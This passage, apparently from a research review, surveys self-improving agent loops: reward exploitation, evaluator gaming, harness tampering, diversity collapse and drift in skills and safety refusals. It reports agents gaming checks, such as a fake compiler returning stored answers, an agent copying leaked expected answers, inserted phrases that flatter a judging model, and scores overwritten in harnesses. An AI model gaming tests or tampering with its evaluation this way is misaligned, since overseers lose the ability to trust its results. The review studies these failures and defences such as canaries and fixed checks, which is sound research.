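The current version of *SpecBench* has 30 larger tasks, ranging from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The visible tests check each feature separately, and the held-out tests combine those features. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows one at a time, while a held-out test might require both in one query.

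Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but weaker models did much worse on the held-out ones. The gap between the two pass rates also tended to grow with the size of the program. The level that only the worst tenth of runs exceeded rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code, although size was only a rough guide (R² = 0.21). Four programs show how differently a gap can arise:

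| Program | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete but genuine C compiler | 53% | 43% |
| "Compiler" made of stored answers | 97% | 0% |
| Database whose features do not work together | 100% | 35% |
| C compiler written by a model under human supervision | 97.8% | 83.3% |

The first two came from the same search. The agent had already written a genuine compiler when it produced a program that recognised the visible test cases and returned prewritten answers. The search selected the fake compiler because it scored higher.

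Deliberate exploits like this were rare. In the more typical case of the database, the agent had written a separate piece of code for each feature, and the pieces could not share information. The supervised compiler shows that a gap can appear without any exploitation. Its developers had used a different test suite, which contained only valid programs, and the compiler accepted many invalid ones.

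*SpecBench* also offers a rough check on whether keeping the best version widens the gap. It compares three search methods. One always continues from the latest version and returns the last one, a second is similar but keeps the version with the highest visible score, and a third branches. With OpenAI's agent Codex, keeping the best version produced the largest gap. With Claude Code, the gap was between 43 and 48 points under every method. With the open-source agent OpenCode, the branching search had the largest gap. Longer searches did not close the gap, and in several settings they widened it. Keeping the best version can clearly preserve an exploit, as it did with the compiler, but these results do not show that it increases the average gap.

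### Answers within reach and judges that reward the wrong thing

An agent can also exploit a test without changing the evaluator. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes loops that ran in commercial use for several months, rewriting the instructions of agents that reviewed contracts, legal compliance and code. In early runs, the agents could read files, and the workspace still held earlier evaluation results and the expected answers. One agent copied the answers to a set of 47 contract cases and scored 100%.

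With the old results deleted and the agent's tools removed, the same instructions scored 68.1%. Losing the tools may have made some cases harder, so copying may not explain the whole difference. But on each of six sets of cases, runs that could access the answers scored 100%, while runs without access scored between 35.3% and 88.9%.

An error in the test's answer key exposed the copying. In one case, the key listed an ordinary full stop as a serious violation that the agent should flag. No sound analysis would give that answer, so a perfect score was evidence that the answers had leaked.

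Other loops exploited a judging model. In one, the model that rewrote the agent's instructions added an instruction to begin every explanation with words the judge favoured. The share of explanations the judge passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent did not get better at finding defects.

Another loop was meant to bring a judge's ratings of code closer to people's. The rewriting model replaced the judge's entire list of criteria with a placeholder, and the judge stopped giving ratings in the required format. The scoring program filled in a default rating of 3 out of 5. This happened to be closer to the human average than the judge's real ratings had been, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the loop accepted the change.

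This result could occur without any of the models intending it. In an ordinary evaluation, the default rating would have produced some wrong scores, but in the loop it also determined which version the system kept. A wrong label can have the same effect. One loop deleted the tax rules from an agent's instructions after a data error marked a correct finding about missing tax clauses as a false alarm.

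AlphaEvolve's candidates cannot edit the evaluation function, but they can still exploit it through what they return. Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues studied 11 mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve for three months and created more than 2,300 experiments (*Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, 2026). One mathematician found that a program had defined its own kind of list and changed what the list's length meant. Another said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating."

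AlphaEvolve's interface includes a model that checks each experiment for known loopholes before the search begins. It caught many common ones, but others still appeared during the search. The mathematicians therefore often began with a short run, examined the results and tightened the evaluation before starting a run lasting days. Bäuerle and colleagues relied mainly on interviews and messages and did not estimate how often exploits occurred. Their participants were also experts who could recognise a suspicious result, which many users of such loops could not do.

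### An audit of five systems

In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) looked for similar problems in the published records of five systems. They used a language model, GPT 5.6 Luna, to flag code changes in each round that compromised how the system ran, scored, recorded or selected its candidates, or what it passed on to later rounds. One example is a change that overwrites a measured accuracy with a perfect score before saving it.

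| System | What it changes | Rounds with at least one finding | Average findings carried by the final best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | Designs for agents | 84.6% | Records insufficient |
| HyperAgents | Agents and parts of the improvement procedure | 73.6% | 5.2 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Coding agents | 63.1% | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | Research files, but not its own scaffold | 29.6% | 1.0 |
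| AFlow | Workflows | 18.3% | 0.3 |

In HyperAgents and the Darwin Gödel Machine, some findings from the first ten rounds remained in the best agent after 80 to 100 rounds, as expected from the argument about inheritance. This persistence also conflicts with Sakana AI's account of the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose own reviewers concluded that the changes in their experiments were aimed solely at improving coding ability.

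Part of the conflict comes from how tampering is defined. In the audit, a change counts as tampering if it breaks one of seven conditions, such as keeping complete records, even if it doesn't raise the score, so an ordinary bug in a logging function could qualify. The findings therefore show that selection failed to remove these changes, but not that it favoured them.

The auditor also makes mistakes. Wang and colleagues tested it by planting pairs of edits, one harmful and one harmless, in real code changes. It found 74.9% of the harmful edits and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. A round can contain many edits, which makes a false alarm more likely. With ten harmless edits and independent errors, the chance of at least one would be 48%. The true figure is probably lower, because the planted edits were designed to look more like tampering than ordinary code does. False alarms would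 also accumulate along a lineage, just as real tampering would. The audit is good evidence that these systems need checking, but its percentages are too uncertain to use as rates of cheating.

### A lineage that exploited less

Exploitation does not always increase. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested three agents from a single lineage, produced by a loop that rewrites the code of an AI research agent. They used kernel tasks that the loop had not used, and checked whether each kernel's speed gain remained when they put the kernel into a program that trains a model. They tested 38 pairs of kernels and training programs.

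The first agent exploited the visible score on 55% of the pairs (about 21), a later one on 39% (about 15), and the final one on 32% (about 12). An agent that the company's engineers had developed by hand exploited it on 39%. The drop from the first agent to the final one is about twice its standard error if the pairs are independent, but they are not fully independent because the same kernel can appear in several of them. The last drop, of three pairs, could easily be chance.

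One plausible reason for the fall is how the loop chose which agents to keep. Each agent saw only a visible score while it worked on a task, but the loop compared agents by their results on hidden data. An agent that exploited the visible score would gain only if the trick also worked on the hidden data. Srikanth and colleagues did not run a version of the loop that selected agents by visible score, so they could not test this explanation.

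The final agent had also acquired some safeguards. Its prompts included a reminder that a hidden test would decide the score and that the model should prefer solutions that generalise. Another change was meant to stop the agent from choosing a solution because of one lucky score, but it never changed the agent's choice. The loop had also repaired a scoring script that marked every test case as failed whenever one crashed. The researchers do not know which changes, if any, reduced exploitation.

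### Fixed checks and impossible cases

In response to the failures in the commercial loops, Wahi took the final decision away from the judging model. In the revised system, one model proposes a change to the agent's instructions and another reviews it, but ordinary code can reject the change even if the reviewer approves it. The code limits how much each change can add, searches for new instructions to read files or run commands, and checks that the required output format is the same. If a change passes, the system reruns the practice tasks and undoes the change if the pass rate falls. When there are enough cases, it also reserves other tasks for a held-out test.

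Wahi also turned the faulty answer key into a deliberate safeguard. Each set of tests can include a canary, a case that no legitimate analysis can pass. In a set of 47 cases with one canary, a sound agent can score at most 46, so a score of 47 triggers an investigation.

In about 50 rounds, these checks blocked or reversed 13 changes. In six cases, the reviewing model had approved a change that then lowered the score, once from 88.9% to 33.3%. Three more changes contained instructions for the agent to read files or run commands, one was the placeholder, and one passed a canary. The remaining two were rejected for containing too many examples, because the limit in the proposing model's instructions did not match the limit in the code. There is no count of the exploits that got through, so the share the checks caught is unknown.

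Fixed checks apply the same rule regardless of any argument a model makes. But a search for forbidden phrases misses an instruction worded in a new way, and a canary catches only an agent that gets it right. It would miss an agent that copied most of the answers but got the canary wrong, or one that flattered the judge without seeing any answers.

Changing the judge's instructions did not help much either. Over four rounds of revisions to its criteria, the judge's exact agreement with reference ratings of 54 code directories fell from 46.3% to 42.6%. Requiring it to write its reasons before its score then raised agreement to 51.9%. Most of the reference ratings came from another model.

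Zhao and colleagues tested two other remedies. One was to show the agent more demanding tests. On a database task, adding tests that combined features cut the gap from 35 points to 9, but on the C compiler the gap grew by 25 points. Better tests seem to help when the agent can do the work but has had no reason to, and may not help when the work is too hard for it.

The other remedy was self-critique, in which the model reviews its own search for signs of exploitation. When the model did this after every new best score, the exploitation rate fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on the kernel tasks but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on the algorithm tasks. Triggering the reviews at random with different probabilities also gave inconsistent results. The model may be a poor judge of how it has just raised its own score, and the review does not change which candidates score well.

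### Barring flagged candidates from parenthood

A loop can use a separate model to look for exploits and keep flagged candidates from becoming parents. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) tested this in a system called Vesper. The task was to fit 26 circles into a square without overlaps and maximize the sum of their radii. The best valid results are about 2.636, but without the detector, the stronger of two models produced programs with reported scores above ten billion.

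| Model | Detector | Candidates flagged | Best valid score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | On | 7.8% | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Off | Not checked | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | On | 0% | 2.62721 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | Off | Not checked | 2.63586 |

The table shows the version in which agents could not consult a database of earlier attempts. With the database, the detector flagged 16.6% of the stronger model's candidates, and both models' best valid scores were lower with the detector on than with it off. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that detection becomes more necessary as models improve. Their results support the claim that the stronger model exploited more, but they do not show that detection led to better solutions. For the weaker model, which produced no detected exploits, the checks used tokens that could have gone into the search. Each version had only two runs.

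*SpecBench* found that stronger models had smaller gaps. Both findings can be true, because a stronger model can be better both at finding loopholes and at doing the work properly. The circle-packing evaluator has an obvious weakness, while the *SpecBench* tasks mostly test whether a model can build a large program that works as a whole.

False results are also unusually easy to discard in circle packing. The researchers could exclude any score above 3 as impossible. Most tasks have no known maximum, and a false score of 80% may look like a real improvement.

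A detector misses some exploits, and a long search gives them many chances to get through. In the earlier example, 2% of new versions contained a trick. If a detector misses a quarter of them, as GPT 5.6 Luna did with planted edits, 0.5% of new versions contain an undetected trick. Over 100 rounds, the chance that at least one trick gets through is 39%, compared with 87% without a detector. A trick that gets through has the same advantage in selection as it would without a detector. Barring known exploits therefore delays a takeover, and it works best if the loop also rechecks its highest scorers and their ancestors.

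### Evaluators that evolve

A fixed evaluator gives a loop unlimited time to find its weaknesses. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, describe a system that improves its evaluators along with its agents. The name refers to the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, which holds that species must keep adapting because their competitors do. The system extends the Huxley-Gödel Machine and works in stages:

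1. It freezes one evaluator and uses it to score agents for a set period.
2. Meanwhile, it develops new evaluators and tests them on a ground-truth anchor, a fixed set of examples with human labels or objective answers.
3. At the end of the period, a new evaluator replaces the old one only if it scores higher on the anchor.
4. The system erases every score that depended on the old evaluator and rescores agents as needed.

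In some experiments, the system also collects agent outputs that the old evaluator accepted. Later evaluators are scored on rejecting these outputs as well as on getting the labelled examples right.

The anchor prevents agents and evaluators from simply coming to agree with each other. If Q is an evaluator's true score on the anchor, and every estimate of Q is within η of the truth, then after a replacement

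Q(new evaluator) ≥ Q(old evaluator) − 2η

If estimates are accurate to within three percentage points, for example, a new evaluator can be at most six points worse than the old one. If the system tests every evaluator on the whole anchor without error, η is zero and each replacement must be an improvement. This guarantee covers only the examples in the anchor, not new outputs from agents that have spent many rounds learning what an evaluator accepts.

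Erasing the old scores removes the advantage an agent gained by exploiting the old evaluator. But the agent and its code stay in the archive, so the new evaluator still has to detect the exploit. Rewarding evaluators for rejecting previously accepted outputs makes detection more likely, but some of those outputs may have been correctly accepted. The labelled examples limit how indiscriminately an evaluator can reject outputs.

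On DeepSWE, a set of coding tasks, an evolving code reviewer supplemented the benchmark's tests. The best agent passed 82.1% of the held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for a search with fixed evaluators. In an experiment on writing scientific papers, a panel of AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of the papers from agents that had evolved with their reviewers, compared with 21.8% of those from the comparison agents. Earlier reviewers had been too lenient with AI papers. The extra reward for rejecting accepted outputs also produced reviewers that were equally strict with human and AI papers.

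The coding result is the stronger evidence because executable tests checked whether the work was correct, whereas the agents that wrote papers may have partly learned what AI reviewers rate highly. Iacob and colleagues show that evaluators can improve during a search, but not how much exploitation this prevents, because neither comparison measures how often agents exploited their evaluators. The method also needs a trustworthy set of labelled examples to start from, which doesn't exist for many tasks.

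## How loops lose variety

A loop with a sound evaluator can still stall if its candidates become too alike. This loss of variety has three causes, which often act together. Selection lets the descendants of one candidate crowd out the rest. Random resampling eliminates types by chance, even when every candidate is equally good. The language model that writes the candidates also tends to repeat itself.

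### Selection and chance

Suppose a loop holds 20 candidates and replaces them all each round with modified copies. The loop is twice as likely to copy one candidate as any of the others, and that candidate's descendants inherit the advantage. Leaving chance aside, the ratio of this family to the rest starts at 1 to 19 and doubles every round. The family makes up 63% of the population after five rounds and 98% after ten.

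Suppose that all 20 candidates are different but equally good, so the loop picks each copy's parent at random. It will pick some candidates several times and others never. On average, about seven of the 20 leave no copies in the first round, and their types are permanently lost.

In a population of N, two new members have the same parent with probability 1/N, in which case they are of the same type. Otherwise, they differ as often as two members of the old population did. If H₀ is the chance that two members differ at the start, the expected chance after t rounds is

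Hₜ = (1 − 1/N)ᵗ H₀

With N = 20, this chance shrinks by 5% per round and falls by about 92% over 50 rounds. With N = 100, it falls by about 39% over the same period. The formula leaves out the new variation that real loops add each round. An archive that deletes nothing can't lose a type this way, although the loop may stop building on that type.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) separates the effects of selection and chance. Each new agent inherited a mutated prompt from an existing agent, and the experimenters traced every lineage back to its founder. When they selected for low token use, agents used fewer tokens but became less accurate, and the most successful founder's descendants made up 93% of the final population on average, compared with 47% when they selected for accuracy and 32% with no selection. The whole final population came from one founder in 8 of the 10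 runs with selection by token use and in none of the 10 runs without selection. Agents with a common founder can still differ because their prompts keep mutating, but whatever the other founders did differently is lost.

### Edits that return to the same programs

In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) removed selection to see what a language model does by itself. They used a tiny programming language for steering an agent around a grid, with commands such as "if", "while" and "turn left". A model received a program and wrote one changed version, which became the next input. They accepted every valid edit and continued for 300 edits, using 50 differently worded instructions and three starting programs.

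They counted how many different structures each chain visited. A structure is what remains of a program after removing details such as whether the agent turns left or right. In 87% of the 150 chains, the language model visited fewer than 20 structures in 300 edits, so over 93% of its edits returned to a structure it had already produced. One chain spent most of its edits alternating between two programs. Classical random mutation, which replaces a random part of the program with a randomly generated one, visited about 143 structures per chain.

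The number of structures a chain visited depended heavily and unpredictably on the wording of the instruction. Chains visited 140 structures on average when the instruction asked for "exploratory modifications", about as many as with random mutation, but only 1.7 when it asked for "a small mutation". The number also depended on the model. One chain with Claude Sonnet 4 visited a single structure, while one with GPT-5 Mini in reasoning mode visited 225.

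These results show a tendency, but the rates may not carry over to real loops. The language is far smaller than Python. Most chains used one small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and the other models had only four chains each. The model saw only the current program, with no scores or earlier attempts. Gurkan and colleagues did not run the programs, so the random edits may have produced many useless new structures. They advise running a short chain without selection before a search, to find an instruction that keeps producing new designs.

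Showing the model more history can make repetition worse. Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *PACEvolve* that a long record of failed attempts keeps a model close to the ideas in that record. In their example runs, a search that did not find a good solution early stayed stuck. Short failure records helped MetaShare's agents, however, so the length and form of the record probably matter.

### Varied candidates with the same design

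A population can look varied even when all its members share the same underlying idea. In *An Important Bottleneck in LLM Optimizers*, Ran, Jia and colleagues (2026) call this principle-level collapse. A principle here is the design idea that a family of candidates shares. In one of their tasks, a loop had 5,000 evaluations to design a molecule with five desired properties. They treated a molecule's scaffold, the core to which its side groups attach, as its principle.

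A run counted as showing strong signs of collapse if its best score was well below the best known, its 50 best molecules were built on very few scaffolds, and its progress had almost stopped with at least 30% of the budget left. Of 40 runs, 23 showed strong signs and 13 showed limited signs, usually because they met only two of the three conditions. The other four did not show enough evidence of collapse.

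The researchers measured the number of scaffolds in a way that accounts for how common each one is. If πₚ is the share of the 50 best molecules with scaffold p, the effective number is

N_eff = exp(−Σₚ πₚ ln πₚ)

The effective number of scaffolds is 2 when two scaffolds have 25 molecules each, but 1.1 when the split is 49 to 1. With the four main models, this number fell from about 40 early in the search to between 1 and 3 at the end. The molecules still looked fairly different by a standard measure of chemical difference, which fell from about 0.85 to between 0.46 and 0.59. With GPT-4o, 83% of proposed molecules were unique, yet the ten best in each of its five runs had the same scaffold.

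Counting duplicates, comparing text, and even counting scaffolds can miss a loss of variety. A system called PiEvo kept about 31 effective scaffolds on average. But in one of its runs, about 90% of the last 1,000 attempts followed a single strategy of building large rings, and the best score stopped at 3.9, below the best known score of 4.7. A useful measure has to capture differences in approach, and someone has to decide what counts as a different approach. For coding agents, comparing which tasks each version solves, as GEA does, is probably more informative than comparing their code.

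Ran and colleagues did not separate the causes of the collapse, but a related experiment on kernels for graphics chips suggests that selection played a part. When a new method's first kernel was slower than the best so far, the loop made only a few more attempts with that method. The method that human experts used almost always started slower. This is only an association, since a method that starts badly may also be hard for the model to develop.

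### More randomness and separate islands

Ran and colleagues tried to remedy this on the molecule task by making the proposals more varied. They tested several methods, each applied from the start of the search.

| Change to the search | Runs | Runs with strong signs of collapse | Average best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 16 | 4.03 |
| One proposal in ten ignores existing candidates | 20 | 14 | 4.05 |
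| Web search | 20 | 9 | 4.11 |
| Higher temperature | 15 | 8 | 4.09 |
| Two models propose candidates | 5 | 4 | 4.17 |
| Several models, one of which trains during the search | 5 | 0 | 4.29 |

They describe the benefits as limited and inconsistent. Web search and a higher temperature made strong signs of collapse less common. The three models that allowed a higher temperature had shown these signs in 13 of 15 runs without it. But the scores barely improved, and only 4 of these 65 altered runs scored above 4.6. The last two rows used different models from the rest, so they are weaker evidence about the remedy.

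The researchers then told each model the design idea behind the best known molecules, without showing it any of them. With this hint from the start, DeepSeek V4 Flash matched the best known score of 4.70 on average, and Claude Sonnet 5 reached 4.62. GPT-5.4 improved only to 4.26, and Qwen3.5 did slightly worse than without the hint. Apparently, some models had lacked only the idea, while others could not turn it into good molecules.

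Islands protect variety by limiting how far one family can spread. If 100 candidates all start out different and are resampled in a single pool, the chance that two of them differ falls to about 61% after 50 rounds. If they are split into five islands of 20 with no exchange, each island loses variety much faster, but members of different islands always differ, so the overall chance is about 82% after 50 rounds and never falls below 81%.

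Exchanging members between islands weakens the protection that separation gives to variety, but too little exchange can leave an island stuck on a poor design. In a circle-packing experiment in *Towards Diverse Scientific Hypothesis Search with Large Language Models* (2026), frequent migration effectively merged two islands into one population. With another method, the two populations stayed completely separate, but one remained in a low-scoring region and contributed nothing to the best candidates.

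### Filtering ideas and going back

PACEvolve compares ideas rather than finished code. A model checks each new idea against a stored list and merges it with an existing entry if the concept is the same. The system removes weak ideas from the list but keeps a permanent record of them, so the search does not try them again.

If the search still slows down, the system backtracks. Let sₜ be the lowest error found by round t and r the target error. Progress in a round is the share of the remaining gap that it closed,

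Rₜ = (sₜ₋₁ − sₜ) / (sₜ₋₁ − r)

and momentum is a running average of progress,

mₜ = βmₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)Rₜ

where β is between 0 and 1. If the target is zero, cutting the error from 0.10 to 0.08 gives a progress of 0.2. A round with no improvement gives zero, so momentum shrinks by the factor β. When it drops below a threshold, the system returns to an earlier state, usually one from near the start, and clears everything that came later from the model's prompt.

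Yan and colleagues added these parts one at a time and tested each version on recovering an equation of motion from data, using ten runs of 1,000 rounds. Managing the list of ideas improved the average and best runs, but the worst runs still made little progress. Pruning removes weak ideas, but a mediocre idea survives if it is the best so far, and it continues to influence the model. Backtracking eliminated the worst runs but made the best ones slightly worse, because it left fewer rounds for refining good solutions. The last addition let a stalled island either backtrack or borrow from a more successful island, which improved the average without bringing back the worst runs.

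The experiment doesn't show the effect of the filter for repeated ideas separately, because the filter came together with the pruning. ShinkaEvolve, which also filters out candidates too similar to earlier ones, had the worst single run in the comparison. Such a filter evidently doesn't always prevent a stall, though the systems differ in many other ways.

### New islands and new tactics

*AdaEvolve* (2026) presents a system that starts with two islands and adds another when progress has nearly stopped on all of them. The new island starts from a program chosen at random from the archive of those already found. When progress stalls, the system can also prompt a separate model with the problem, the evaluator and recent failures to suggest a different approach. The table shows average scores over three runs on circle packing and on writing a filter for noisy data.

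| Version | Circle packing | Noise filter |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 2.629 | 0.718 |
| Always two islands | 2.619 | 0.551 |
| Always five islands | 2.589 | 0.609 |
| No new tactics | 2.521 | 0.548 |

Removing the new tactics hurt performance most on both tasks. In one circle-packing run, the score had stalled at 2.541 when the separate model suggested using a numerical optimiser, and the next round reached 2.610.

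The evidence for adding islands is weaker. On circle packing, the gain over two fixed islands is only 0.010. On the noise filter, the 0.718 in the table matches the system's best run elsewhere in *AdaEvolve*, where the average is 0.698. The system never added an island in that best run, so new islands can't explain the seemingly large gain over the version with two.

### Reaching a different family of designs

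A search can also start with several families of solutions instead of finding them later. *LEVI* (Tanveer, 2026) describes a system that first prompts a model for a series of solutions, each different from the previous ones, and keeps even those that score badly. The system then saves the best solution of each kind in an archive like the one MAP-Elites uses. A small model makes about 90% of the edits. For the rest, a larger model receives good solutions from several families and must propose one that belongs to none of them.

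Without the varied starting solutions, the average score fell from 50.2 to 42.3 on a task of scheduling jobs on cheap cloud machines that can shut down at any time, and from 68.3 to 62.8 on a task of ordering database transactions. Using cruder features to sort solutions into kinds lowered the score by five points on the cloud task but barely lowered it on the database task. The larger model's proposals mattered most on a third task, balancing work across the chips that run an AI model. The system scored 63.9 with them and 57.2 without them, because the small model never found the better families of solutions. Each version had three runs.

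The distance between two families also matters. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched for a rule for what a language model should delete from its cache, the store of intermediate results it builds while reading a long text. A good family of rules combines three signals of how much attention each part of the text receives. They started four runs from a rule that used five other signals. These runs used 9 to 12 islands, populations of 400 or 600, and temperatures from 0.7 to 1.2, whereas an earlier run had used 3 islands and a population of 200.

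None of the four runs reached the better family of rules in 500 rounds. When the rules had to delete 88% of the cache, the best rule from these runs scored 68.2, compared with 84.6 for the best rule in that family. Two runs at first appeared to score 95.6, but their rules deleted nothing. The run with the highest temperature produced one of the worst rules, which scored 20.6.

The three signals were already available, and the program's documentation listed them. The researchers then rewrote the starting program so that the code the model was editing required the signals as inputs. A 500-round run from this program used one of the three and scored 90.1 when deleting 83% of the cache, close to the better family's 91.2. A longer run found a rule that used all three but later replaced it with one that scored higher by deleting nothing, so reward exploitation can also cause diversity loss.

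These runs all used the same mid-sized model, and only one run of each kind crossed over to the better family. Poudel and colleagues accept that a stronger model might have done so without help. Still, the results fit those from the molecule task and AdaEvolve, where more random proposals helped less than information about a different approach.

### When convergence is success

A search that has found the best design should stop exploring others. In one of Ran and colleagues' tasks, the search had to choose four dolphins from a social network of 62 so that their average state tracked that of the whole group. The searches concentrated on a few dolphins and stopped improving early, but the network is small enough to check every combination, and each method's average error was within 5% of the best possible. In a kernel task, 24 of 25 runs ended with at most two methods, and all 25 produced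 kernels more than twice as fast as an expert's.

Maintaining variety also uses evaluations that could have gone to improving a good design. On LEVI's database task, every good solution belonged to one family, so there was little to gain from looking for others. With a fixed budget of 50 cents, the version without a larger model scored 67.4 and the full system 64.7. In AdaEvolve, five fixed islands sharing 100 rounds did worse than two on circle packing but better on the noise filter, so the best number of islands depends on the task.

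A diverse archive can also contain many poor candidates. In Tanveer's comparison, the version without varied starting solutions had the most diverse archive on both scheduling tasks, but many of its entries scored badly. The full system's archive was more useful, though less diverse.

It is hard to tell whether a loop has converged too early without a better solution to compare it with. Ran and colleagues could diagnose harmful collapse because they knew how good a molecule or kernel could be, but the designer of a new agent usually doesn't know the equivalent. The designer can use part of the budget to run fresh searches from different starting designs. If one of them does better, the original loop stopped too early. If they all arrive at the same design, it may be the best one, or the model may just tend to produce it.

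## How saved skills and safeguards drift

Drift is gradual change in saved content or behaviour that no test required. Unlike reward exploitation, it need not raise the score. It may leave the score unchanged or affect something the loop never scored, so the results don't reveal it. The agent may lose useful knowledge from a skill, or a safeguard such as its refusal of harmful requests.

### Thirty rewrites without feedback

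Models often revise saved skills without testing the result, for example to shorten them or adapt them to a new project. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, studied what happens when a model does this repeatedly. They gave each of six models a skill written by an expert, a one-sentence description of its topic, and an instruction to find problems and improve it. Each model revised the skill thirty times, starting each round from its previous version, without seeing a task or a score. An agent running on the same model then used the final version.

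On SkillsBench, a set of 87 tasks in areas such as science, finance and office work, the agents' average pass rate fell from 40.2% with the original skills to 25.7% after thirty rewrites. Almost half of the drop came with the first rewrite. One model did slightly better after its first rewrite, but all six were at least 10 points worse by the thirtieth.

Average accuracy on a set of logic questions fell from 86.2% to 71.4%, about what the models achieved with no skill. On medical calculations, it fell from 89.7% to 78.7%, slightly below the 81.1% they achieved without a skill.

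Each agent attempted each SkillsBench task only once in the main comparison, but the result held up in repeated runs. One model did worse with the rewritten skills in all 16 of its full evaluations. Given 16 tries at each task, it solved 75.3% of the tasks at least once with the original skills and 63.2% with the rewritten ones.

### What disappears first

A model rewriting a skill without feedback can draw only on the current text and on what it would write about the topic anyway. To see what each model would write anyway, Guo and colleagues had it write ten skills from the one-sentence topic alone. The wording of the rewrites moved towards these versions over the first five rounds and then changed little.

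They also split the experts' skills into items, such as list entries, paragraphs and blocks of code, and had a model judge which items each document contained. After thirty rewrites, 84.2% of the items that appeared in all ten unaided versions had survived, compared with 23.1% of the items that appeared in none. When items in this second group disappeared from the SkillsBench skills in the first rewrite, only 6% of them were present after the thirtieth.

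The researchers restored the missing items to test whether their loss had caused the decline. Restoring the items that a model had never written unaided raised the SkillsBench pass rate from 25.7% to 34.5%. Restoring the other lost items raised it to 30.1%, and restoring all of them raised it to 35.8%. The rate was still below the original 40.2%, so some of the decline had another cause, perhaps material that the models had added.

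A second experiment, run with two of the models, controlled for the amount of text by cutting up to a quarter of each original skill. The pass rate fell by an average of 4.6 points when the cuts removed items that the model had never written unaided, and rose by 0.6 points when they removed the same number of words of other material. Each version was run once per task, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the result agrees with the first experiment.

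The proposed remedy, SkillDiff, leaves the expert's text unchanged. It tags every item that appears in none of the ten unaided versions and adds an instruction for the agent to include those items in its plan as written. Across the six models, the SkillsBench pass rate rose by an average of 4.8 points, with gains ranging from 1.1 to 12.6 points. The smallest gain amounts to one task, and repeated evaluations of one agent with the same skill had a standard deviation of about four points, so the evidence for any one model is weak. The comparison was with untagged skills, so it doesn't show whether tagging randomly chosen items would also help.

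The losses were larger when the text was a set of rules. Two models rewrote the policies that a customer-service agent had to follow for an airline and a shop. One agent's pass rate fell from 64.0% to 25.6%, and the other's from 72.6% to 18.9%. A company's rules are partly arbitrary, so a model probably can't reconstruct them from general knowledge. Restoring the rules that the models had never written on their own raised the pass rates to 48.2% and 37.8%, while restoring the other lost text made almost no difference.

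### Context collapse

Rewriting can also destroy a store of lessons in a single step. Zhang and colleagues, who developed ACE, call this context collapse. They observed it in Dynamic Cheatsheet, an earlier system in which a model repeatedly rewrites the agent's whole memory. On AppWorld, the memory had grown to 18,282 tokens by step 60, and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model cut the memory to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved with no memory.

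This is one example, so it doesn't show how often such a collapse happens. But every full rewrite risks losing any of the entries. If an entry has a 99% chance of surviving each rewrite, it has about a 55% chance of surviving 60 of them. ACE's small edits avoid most of this risk because they leave the rest of the playbook unchanged.

An uncompressed memory makes the prompt longer, but caching can reduce the added cost. When ACE ran on GPT-5.1, 91.8% of the input tokens came from a cache of text the provider had already processed, which cut the input bill by 82.6%. Saving money is therefore a weaker reason to compress a memory than its length suggests.

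### Four ways to lose safeguards

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for misevolution, their term for unintended harm from self-improvement. They examined changes to an agent's weights, memory, tools and workflow.

Researchers tested models whose weights had been updated by training on tasks the models generated themselves. All became less safe, even though the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. When the researchers repeated one kind of training for 200 steps, safety declined gradually. Another agent, which had trained itself to operate a computer, lost its ability to refuse harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites. A short round of safety training raised one model's share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

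*Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) reports a similar decline in three model families. The models refused 96% to 99% of harmful requests at first and about 70% to 75% after 500 steps of self-improvement. Most of the decline happened in the first 200 steps.

Shao and colleagues measured how memory and workflow affect responses to requests for harmful code. The memory held strategies that a coding agent had summarised from its bug fixes over three rounds. AFlow had produced the workflow over 20 rounds of searching for a better way to solve Python exercises.

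| What the loop changed | Measure | Before | After | After with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Harmful requests carried out | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Harmful requests carried out | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The remedy for memory was an instruction to treat past experience as a reference and decide independently, and the remedy for the workflow was an instruction to pay attention to safety when combining answers. Both instructions helped, but neither restored the original behaviour.

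The new workflow made three attempts at each task, and a final step chose among them. That step tended to prefer the most detailed answer, which could be the most harmful one when the request was harmful. If the three attempts refused independently and the final step refused only when all three did, the refusal rate would fall from 36.3% to 4.8%, close to the 5.6% observed. Attempts at the same request are unlikely to be fully independent, but the calculation shows how an ordinary method for improving answers can remove a safeguard.

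To test tools, the researchers gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. The first task gave the agent a reason to write a tool, and the second called for a similar tool where a security flaw could do harm. Across eight models, agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. In a separate example, an agent wrote a tool to find personal details in customer data and later used it on medical records, where the tool left in ages and postal codes that could identify patients. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) makes the general point that keeping saved content intact doesn't make it safe to reuse.

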